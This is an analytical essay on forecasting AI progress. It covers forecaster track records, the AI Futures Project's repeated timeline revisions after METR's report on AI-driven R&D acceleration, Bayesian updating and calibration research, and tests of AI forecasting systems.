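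Suppose one forecaster gives each of many AI targets a 70% chance of being reached on time, and another gives each a 30% chance. Neither knows which targets are easier. AI reaches 80% of the targets in a fast period and 20% in a slow one.

| Forecaster | Brier score, fast period | Brier score, slow period |
|---|---|---|
| Bullish, 70% on everything | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Sceptical, 30% on everything | 0.41 | 0.17 |

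If fast and slow periods are equally likely, both forecasters score 0.29 on average, worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. But in any one period, the forecaster whose predictions fit its pace will appear to have beaten the other on dozens of questions.

Epoch AI notes that models that score higher on one of the 2025 survey's five benchmarks tend to score higher on the others, perhaps because all five reflect a single underlying ability. Good forecasts on all five are therefore closer to one success than to five. The maths results of 2026 are partly the same surprise as the FrontierMath scores, so they should not count as a separate success for people who forecast fast progress.

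Which side scores better also depends on the period's start and end dates. An analyst would have favoured the sceptics in August 2025 and the bulls nine months later. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that AI might have a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but the new GPT-5 managed two hours and 17 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter called this strong evidence against the very fast growth in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario. The commenter could not see how any model would beat that figure eightfold that year, and none did, since the best 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours the following April. By May, however, Claude Mythos had beaten the 25-minute figure more than sevenfold.

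Forecasters have erred in both directions, so selection doesn't fully explain their errors. An analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and publication counts. In the 2025 survey, people who expected a lot from AI overestimated public concern about it. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who predicted faster change on every question would have been wrong about all of these except benchmarks.

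### Learning to extrapolate

People who expected fast progress have a good argument that they weren't just lucky. Many of them had extrapolated from past trends, a method that people learn by reading. Todd blames several poor forecasts on two technical mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, while scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since. The Cybench miss also suggests that studying trends helps, if Epoch AI is right that some people never looked at the trend.

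Extrapolation still leaves plenty of room for error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, describes one such forecast. In January 2026 the best 50% horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, which meant doubling about every five months, compared with seven for the LEAP experts. Within two months METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that the forecast was much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra's conclusion was more a judgment about the trend than a confirmed error.

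Looking up newer data could have improved on the median revenue forecast in the 2025 survey, but most of the error would have remained. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the newer figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents used growth rates whose upper end was threefold a year. Applying that rate to the newer figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, closer to the true $30.4 billion than the median of $16 billion but still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

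Knowing how a measure works can also change how much an analyst should trust its trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who fits a trend line to the easier period may overestimate progress in the years that follow.

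If extrapolation explains most of the close readers' advantage, forecasters should be able to get it by reading enough to find a reliable data series, its latest value and some idea of what it measures. Further reading would then help only if it let them predict when the trend was about to change. The fairest test would compare each forecaster with a mechanical extrapolation made on the same day. Individual forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did not beat that standard.

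## The AI Futures Project's repeated revisions

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress full time, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its best-known members, publish new forecast dates every few months. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that forecasters' judgments generally become more accurate as they learn more facts and consider more arguments. After publishing the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, the team moved its dates later, then moved them earlier in three updates in 2026.

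### The milestones and the dates

The team has changed its milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* covered the first milestone below, and later updates used the others.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does any coding task that the best engineer at an AGI company does, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
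| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | After 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2031 or 2032 (inferred) |
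| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | 2030 (inferred) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The inferred dates are based on the team's statements that Lifland's forecast moved about as far as Kokotajlo's in April and that the dates changed only slightly by August.

The last revision was larger than the table shows. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to do all the coding and also choose and interpret the research, so it should arrive no earlier than an Automated Coder. Lifland therefore brought his date forward by at least two years in less than three months.

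Newspapers exaggerated the revision in 2025 by comparing the team's old modes (the single most likely dates) with its new medians, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* (2026). The team's medians were already later than the scenario's dates when AI 2027 came out.

Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

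### The shape of the trend

The original forecast used two methods. One extended the trend in METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on the machine learning benchmark RE-Bench, then added time for the gap between benchmarks and real work. In 2025 an outside critic objected to the structure of both methods, including the assumption that the time horizon might grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

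The assumption about whether doubling times shrink can matter more than the data. Suppose AI's time horizon is 90 minutes, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches ten years of human work in about 31 months and becomes infinite after 40 months. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches ten years in about 55 months and never becomes infinite.

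The team justifies the faster curve by arguing that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog countered that the AI needs only a longer horizon than any human can manage. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software manages a horizon of ten years, which an ordinary exponential trend would eventually reach.

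The AI Futures Project accepted several of the critic's points. It agreed that a graph it had posted didn't show a typical run of its model, and it dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth. It also conceded that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, because the dates it gave didn't fit well with the time-horizon trend. The group admitted that its estimate of the test's maximum score was a guess, but kept it because they thought having no estimate would be worse.

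By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues themselves described "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method. They weren't sure what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they had begun giving more weight to another method. The critic had been right about much of the structure, but being right about it did not show whether the dates were too early or too late.

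### From slower to faster

In 2025 the project moved its forecasts to later dates, and AI progress that year fell behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team estimated that AI's boost to research productivity was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. That figure was low partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

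*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecasts earlier for several reasons. METR had released a new version of its test, and new models had continued the recent fast trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

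A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much these changes mattered. Going from a horizon of 90 minutes to three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes about 12 doublings. That is 66 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 48 months at four. Lowering the target to one year saves another six months. In this example, the lower target accounts for about a quarter of the total shift, and it was based on one forecaster's impression of one model.

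Some of the rest may come from METR's new test. If each doubling on the old test equals about 1.2 doublings on the new one, as Costa estimated, switching tests would shorten a doubling time of 5.5 months to 4.6 without AI improving any faster.

In August the team added methods based on revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

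months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which is May 2028. Starting instead from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey gives 13 months, and starting from 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study, gives 33. Both measurements have known problems. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thought that people who expected AI to help were less likely to join its study. An analyst could therefore move the date by 20 months by choosing a different measurement of current uplift.

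The full model gave similar dates whether it used time horizons, uplift or revenue. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence than the model gave, so he narrowed his range. But the same person had chosen the inputs to all three methods, and the same model had turned them into dates, so the three results were overlapping evidence. The team acknowledged that it might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its views.

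Other members remained much less certain. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Lifland's experience with the 2025 forecast had led him to distrust models. The 2025 model's median was December 2028, but he had chosen 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He made a smaller adjustment of this kind to the new model's forecast because the team had tested that model more thoroughly. In November, new evidence suggested that the new model had a mistake in the opposite direction from those he had allowed for.

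### The November surprise

That evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that scores on an internal index of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and central estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup.

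From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The figure is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the extra speed as a multiple of the old rate. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates would give less than 1.1 and the highest about 2.5.

In August, the model's probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. METR's findings could raise that to 50% only if they were at least 24 times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one. The evidence may not be that strong, given how much METR's estimates depend on judgment. The team mostly concluded that its model had been wrong, which is also reasonable, because the 4% figure doesn't account for the chance that the model is mistaken.

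The team then tried several methods of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher. When it kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods relied on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. According to 凤凰网, the team acknowledges that, although a published curve supports the 1.9 figure, there is much less public evidence for AI's 80% share or the resulting 1.7. An analyst who adopts the November dates is largely trusting METR's judgment of documents that few people have seen.

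According to the update's title, an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 "after all", but the forecasters were less certain. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then had doubts. One was that Anthropic had probably also increased the computing power for experiments, which makes sense when AI is helping researchers do more. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual amount would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments.

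Tadepalli also questioned the uplift that staff reported, which reached 12 in informal polls. Even an uplift of 7 would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli takes to imply an uplift of about 1.3. Because this compares the latest AI with an older one rather than with no AI, it must understate the total benefit. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher, but not by much.

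### Many forecasters, one piece of news

Other forecasters revised their dates at similar times. A chart compiled in April 2026 tracked people who had published at least two AGI forecasts. Most moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart is rough because it mixes definitions of AGI and rounds the forecasts' publication dates to four dates.

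Forecasters who learn the same important fact should revise their dates in the same direction. In 2025, much of the news was about what hadn't happened. In August, for example, Greenblatt noted that much larger training runs had not produced any very large jumps in ability. But when people revise their dates because of the same METR report, their revisions add evidence beyond the report only if they know other relevant facts or noticed something in it that others missed.

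People also disagreed about how much the November report should change forecasts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards that automation then producing runaway progress. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly less than a 50% chance and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz also thought that many of them should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were working.

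### Testing for too much movement

A forecaster who moves their predicted date later one year and earlier the next may be following the evidence or overreacting to it. Augenblick and Rabin's test offers a way to tell which, by comparing how much the forecaster's probabilities move with how much their uncertainty falls. The test relies on the fact that a rational forecaster can't expect their next revision to go in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have revised their forecast that way.

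Let p be the current probability and q the next one, which the forecaster doesn't know yet. For a rational forecaster, the average of q over everything they might learn is p, so:

expected movement = average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

The two are equal for one revision, and therefore for any series of revisions.

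Suppose an analyst's probability that AI research will be automated by 2030 goes from 40% to 25%, then to 45% and 60%. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.15², or 0.085. The uncertainty, which is the probability multiplied by its complement, is 0.24 at both the start (0.4 × 0.6) and the end (0.6 × 0.4), so the forecast has moved a good deal without becoming less uncertain.

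This path may still be rational. If the milestone arrives on time, the last step from 60% to 100% adds 0.16, bringing the total movement to 0.245, close to the 0.24 of uncertainty removed. If it doesn't, the drop to 0% adds 0.36, bringing the total to 0.445, nearly twice the uncertainty removed.

Only an average over many questions can show a habit of excess movement. An analyst would need about 17 unrelated questions to detect an excess of 20%, as in the tournament forecasts, if every question started at 40%. That number assumes a rational forecaster's probabilities would stay at 40% until the answers arrived. If they would instead move to the answers in many small steps, the total movement would vary more by chance, and the analyst would need about 70 questions.

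The AI Futures Project can't supply that many. Its milestones are likely to arrive early or late together, and it has changed their definitions. The three moves in 2026 towards earlier dates are weak evidence of a habit, since three random moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

The test can also identify forecasters who update too slowly, as Mowshowitz suspects many did. Someone who goes from 20% to 100% in eight equal steps accumulates only 0.08 of movement while removing 0.16 of uncertainty. If that happens regularly, they should make bigger revisions sooner.

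### Reading a detailed scenario

Many people know the team's forecasts through *AI 2027*, which describes in detail how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Reading a scenario like this can make its outcome seem more likely even if it contains no new evidence. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes experiments in which experts worked through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. This raised the probabilities they gave to the outcomes described, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes sometimes added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas, even though they were usually the better forecasters.

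A reader may have a good reason to revise their forecast if *AI 2027* gives them a new argument about how AI could speed up research, but not if it only makes 2027 easier to picture. An equally detailed story about slow progress would probably make slow progress seem more likely too, but the probabilities must total 100%, so raising the probability of one period means lowering that of others.

Each extra detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the kind of goals the AIs in their story develop, because any specific guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. AI research could still be automated in 2027 even if that guess is wrong, so readers should judge the milestone separately from the plot.

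The dates in a scenario also tend to be early if each step takes its most likely length. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each most often takes four months but averages six because some delays are very long. The scenario will take 20 months, while the real process would take 30 on average.

Detail makes a scenario easier to check. In August the team estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November it estimated that the speed-up from AI had reached a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in the scenario, where it reaches that level around April 2027.

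## How an analyst can tell whether reading is helping

Outsiders can judge the AI Futures Project's revisions because the team publishes dated forecasts and explains each change. An analyst working alone can keep the same kind of record in a spreadsheet, using the procedure below. "Tested" means experiments compared people who took the step with people who didn't. "Inferred" means the step follows from arithmetic or from research on a related task, and "sensible" means little direct evidence supports it.

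| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Record a probability and a range of dates before reading | Sensible; experiments disagree about the best format |
| Start from a base rate or a trend | Tested, as part of a short training course |
| State in advance which findings would change the forecast, and by how much | Sensible |
| Log each item with its original source and a likelihood ratio | Inferred |
| Write the best case against the forecast | Tested |
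| Score near-term forecasts made in the same way | Tested on short-term questions only |
| Stop when new sources no longer change the forecast | Inferred |

The tests used general knowledge, sport and world politics, and no experiment appears to have tried the whole procedure on AI timelines.

### Before the first article

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, and starts by writing down a 20% chance. Without that number, they would later have to reconstruct their original estimate, which is hard to do honestly after seeing new evidence.

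An analyst can work out a range by dividing the future into periods and giving each a probability: 8% for 2027, 12% for 2028, 20% for 2029–2030, 25% for 2031–2035, 20% for 2036–2050, and 15% for later or never. These probabilities imply an 80% range from early 2028 to some time after 2050. Many people who gave 20% for 2028 would probably state a much narrower range if asked for one directly.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 people to predict the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. When people gave a probability for every temperature interval, the 90% ranges implied by their answers contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for 90% ranges stated directly. In a second experiment, on Washington's temperature, the figures were 74% and 29%. The method improved calibration but did not make the midpoints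 of the ranges more accurate.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, ran ten studies and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. People predicted sports results or other people's preferences, then all rated their confidence in their best guess the same way. Those who had given a probability for every interval were usually more confident, by about five percentage points in the last two studies. Hu and Simmons suspect that the earlier method artificially widened people's ranges, because the form pushes them to put some probability on outcomes they consider impossible. When they asked some people to pick the possible outcomes first, more than 60% later gave probability to outcomes they hadn't picked.

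The two sets of results are compatible. Hu and Simmons also found that ranges taken from the intervals were usually wider than ranges people stated directly. An analyst can therefore fill in the intervals to get a wider range, but should distrust any feeling afterward that their best guess was right all along. Neither set of studies used experts.

The advice to start from a base rate has better support. It was part of the Good Judgment Project's training, which took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% across four years of tournaments. The experiment tested the course as a whole, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the advice about base rates.

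A base rate also protects against the tendency of news to make almost any event seem likelier. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) had small language models forecast 500 events, with and without news articles from before each forecast date. Only 15% of the events happened.

| Forecaster | Average probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen, with news | 49% | 0.250 |
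| Qwen, with less news and a reminder about base rates | 39% | 0.184 |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes, with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| 15% for every event | 15% | 0.127 |

The news helped both models get slightly better at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. But their probabilities rose so much overall that their scores got worse. Giving every event 15% would have beaten both models, although nobody could have known the exact base rate in advance. An analyst who forecasts a varied set of questions can check for the same problem by comparing their average probability before and after reading.

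### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Before opening a report, the analyst should write down what it might contain and how each finding would change the forecast. The average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the current forecast. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that METR's next assessment will find a further speed-up in AI research, and that this would raise their forecast from 20% to 34%. They then have to lower it to 14% if the assessment doesn't find a further speed-up, because 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%.

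An analyst who can name several findings that would raise the forecast, but none that would lower it, has made a mistake. They may already believe the higher number, or they may have overlooked that the absence of those findings should lower the forecast. The sceptics and concerned researchers who debated AI risk in 2023 estimated how resolving their cruxes would change their forecasts, but nobody has shown that doing so makes forecasts more accurate.

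### Five articles about one result

Suppose an AI company announces that its latest model has completed a research project without help. The analyst thinks the company would be 60% likely to announce something like this by now if AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, and 40% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The analyst then reads five items, each of which would justify a ratio of 1.5 on its own.

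| Item | Original source | Ratio if read alone | Ratio to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's announcement | Company's test | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Newspaper story | Company's test | 1.5 | 1 |
| Newsletter | Company's test | 1.5 | 1 |
| Podcast | Company's test | 1.5 | 1 |
| Another forecaster's new dates | Company's test | 1.5 | 1 |
| **All five multiplied** | | **7.6** | **1.5** |

A 20% chance is odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). If the five articles are independent, they justify multiplying those odds by 7.6, which gives 1.9, or a chance of about 65%. If they all report the same result, they justify multiplying by only 1.5, which gives 0.375, or about 27%.

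Counting each copy of the result as separate evidence would be worse than not reading at all. If the right probability is 27%, a forecast of 65% has an expected Brier score of 0.344 (lower is better), while an analyst who read nothing and stayed at 20% could expect 0.204. Reading all five copies and counting the result once gives 0.198, only slightly better than not reading.

Most cases fall between full independence and pure repetition. For each item, the analyst can estimate how many times likelier they would be to see it if the milestone is coming than if it isn't, *given everything already in the log*. The newspaper story gets a ratio of 1 because journalists would have reported the company's announcement whether or not the milestone was coming. If the podcast guest reveals that the project needed less computing power than expected, that detail might have a ratio of 1.1, which would move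 the forecast from 27% to 29%. Like the overlap formula for averaged estimates, this method accounts for shared information, but the analyst doesn't have to guess a correlation.

The log should also include ratios below 1, including for things that should have happened by now and haven't. Its main weakness is that the ratios are guesses, and errors in them multiply. Five independent items raise a 20% forecast to 38% if each has a ratio of 1.2, and to 89% if each has a ratio of 2. Few people could say with confidence whether 1.2 or 2 better describes a given article, so an analyst should try both and treat the gap between the resulting forecasts as part of their uncertainty.

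### Weak and strong evidence

People also tend to misjudge the strength of evidence in a predictable way. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) asked 500 people to judge which of two equally likely possibilities was true after seeing a single clue. The clues came in 16 different strengths. People overreacted to clues with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were.

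Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Under this formula, people treat a ratio of 1.05 as about 1.09, a ratio of 1.5 as about 1.56, and a ratio of 10 as only about 5.3. The next table applies the formula to someone who starts at 20% and updates after each item.

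| Evidence | Correct forecast | Forecast with typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent items, each with a ratio of 1.05 | 40% | 60% |
| One item with a ratio of 10 | 71% | 57% |

The single strong item should move the forecast much further than the twenty weak ones, but this reader would end up slightly more impressed by the weak ones. The problem is probably smaller for someone who weighs all twenty together, because people in the experiment also reacted too little to the number of clues.

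Betting and financial markets show a similar pattern. In more than 20,000 sporting events and 5,500 days of trading in stock-index options, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. Augenblick and colleagues measured this by comparing price movement with the fall in uncertainty, as in the test for excess movement in personal forecasts. They assume that news is usually weak evidence about distant outcomes and strong evidence about near ones. If that is also true of AI, people who follow AI news daily are more likely to overreact to it than to underreact, except when something decisive happens.

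Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people reacted too little to information when judging the present state, and too much to the same information when revising forecasts of what would happen next. An analyst might therefore record what a result shows about today's AI before considering how it should change the forecast date.

Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) argue in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people don't recognise that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and two independent signs are each ten times as likely to appear if it is coming as if it isn't. Either sign alone raises the chance to only 9%, so a reader might average the two and stay at 9%, but together they raise it to 50%. Multiplying the ratios on paper avoids this mistake and also shows how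 little several ratios of 1.05 change a forecast, but it can't correct a ratio that the analyst misjudged.

### The case against the forecast

Writing down reasons for being wrong has direct experimental support, as long as people don't also write down reasons for being right. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had 200 people answer two-option general knowledge questions. After choosing an answer, some wrote the best reason for it, some the best reason against it, and some one of each. Only those who wrote just a reason against it became significantly better calibrated. Writing only a supporting reason made no difference, probably because people were already thinking of supporting reasons.

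Surprisingly, writing one reason for an answer and one against it didn't clearly help. Koriat and colleagues noticed that, in this group, the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason in favour. In an earlier experiment, people who listed every reason they could think of for and against both answers did become better calibrated, but their confidence still depended almost entirely on how strong they thought the supporting reasons were.

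Some people also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 asked to give only contrary reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. An analyst could try to avoid this problem by writing the contrary case on a separate day, or by asking someone who holds the opposite view to write it.

An analyst who puts the chance at 20% mostly expects automation not to arrive by the end of 2028, so the contrary case is that it will. It is easy to argue the wrong side by mistake. For a range of dates, the contrary case is a believable story in which the milestone arrives outside the range. The story has to be believable because Hu and Simmons found that making people consider every possible outcome doesn't reliably lower their confidence. Some people conclude that the alternatives are as unlikely as they had thought.

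Asking the question in reverse is a quicker check. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses about 63,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110%, when they should have totalled 100%. The officials seem to have found it easier to think of reasons why a statement was true than why it was false. An analyst can estimate the chance of "automated by the end of 2028" one week and "still not automated at the end of 2028" the next, then check whether the two estimates total more than 100%.

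### Scoring nearer questions

An analyst can test most directly whether reading helps by forecasting many questions that will close within a few months, once before reading and once after, and comparing the scores. Some questions could be about AI, such as benchmark results, company revenues or the next METR measurement, but others should have nothing to do with the pace of AI progress. The analyst can toss a coin to decide which questions get an hour of reading and which get only a base rate. This would be a small version of an experiment the Good Judgment Project never ran, in which the amount people read is assigned at random.

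Detecting an improvement takes many questions. Suppose reading moves an analyst from 60% to 80% on each question, and events like these happen 80% of the time. Even with this large gain, the analyst would need about 64 independent questions before the average improvement was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. If reading moved them only to 70%, and the events happened 70% of the time, they would need more than 300.

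Serious overconfidence shows up much sooner. A well-calibrated person who makes twenty forecasts with 90% confidence should get about 18 right, and would get 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time. The officials would have failed this test badly, because only 57% of the statements they considered 90% likely were true. Most of those statements were about present facts, so an analyst can take a similar test in an afternoon. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their factual judgments, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

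Feedback on overconfidence can work quickly. The officials who spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement, but they would still have scored better by answering 50% every time. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice) found that less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence among business students who made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks.

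The officials answered the same kind of questions as the earlier groups they had read about, so their results don't show that the benefit extends to other subjects. Koriat and colleagues describe a longer programme in which people got feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Nearly all the improvement came after the first session, and it didn't carry over to questions with different content, so someone who becomes well calibrated about next quarter's benchmark scores may still be overconfident about the automation of research.

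Near-term scores can still reveal bad habits, such as double-counting articles or giving ranges that are too narrow. If an analyst does worse after reading on questions that close in March, they have little reason to think the same reading improves their forecast for 2028. Doing better on the March questions is weaker evidence that the reading does help with 2028, because that forecast also depends on things those questions can't test, such as whether the current trend will last.

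### Asking an AI forecaster

Analysts can run tests on AI forecasting systems that they can't run on themselves, because nobody can unread an article. The best systems are now good enough to make these tests worthwhile. In July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The comparison is approximate because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

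Newer results from Metaculus support the same conclusion. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. However, a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points, so asking more systems isn't necessarily better than asking a few good ones.

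In the five-article example, the analyst could ask a system for its forecast with no articles, with the company's announcement alone, and with all five. If the forecast barely moves with the announcement but jumps when the analyst adds the four copies, the system is counting the same result several times. The analyst would need to run each version several times, because the answers vary by chance. When Lu and Zhang ran one of their small models twice on the same questions and articles, its forecasts differed by six percentage points on average.

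An analyst should compare the forecasts and give less weight to the model's explanations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* removed one article at a time from a small forecasting model's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the model's written reasoning didn't change to match. The paper also found that a larger model's answer was mostly determined before it began to reason, so its explanation may not show how the articles affected the forecast.

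An analyst can also have the system make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. This improved the Brier score of one of Lu and Zhang's models from 0.250 to 0.222, because the number of articles no longer pushed the forecast up. In the five-article example, each forecast would be about 27%, so the median would be too. That is right if all five articles report one result, but far too low if they are independent, in which case the forecast should be 65%. The method replaces the assumption that the articles are independent with the assumption that they all report the same result, so the analyst still has to trace the sources.

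AI systems are also quick at finding base rates. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take a human forecaster a week. But de Neufville warns that these systems can't read some web pages, miss connections that other forecasters would make, and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

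Nobody has shown that AI forecasting systems' skill extends to distant milestones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that one system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Another system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. This agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on the same facts and assumptions, and nobody can score their forecasts until 2040.

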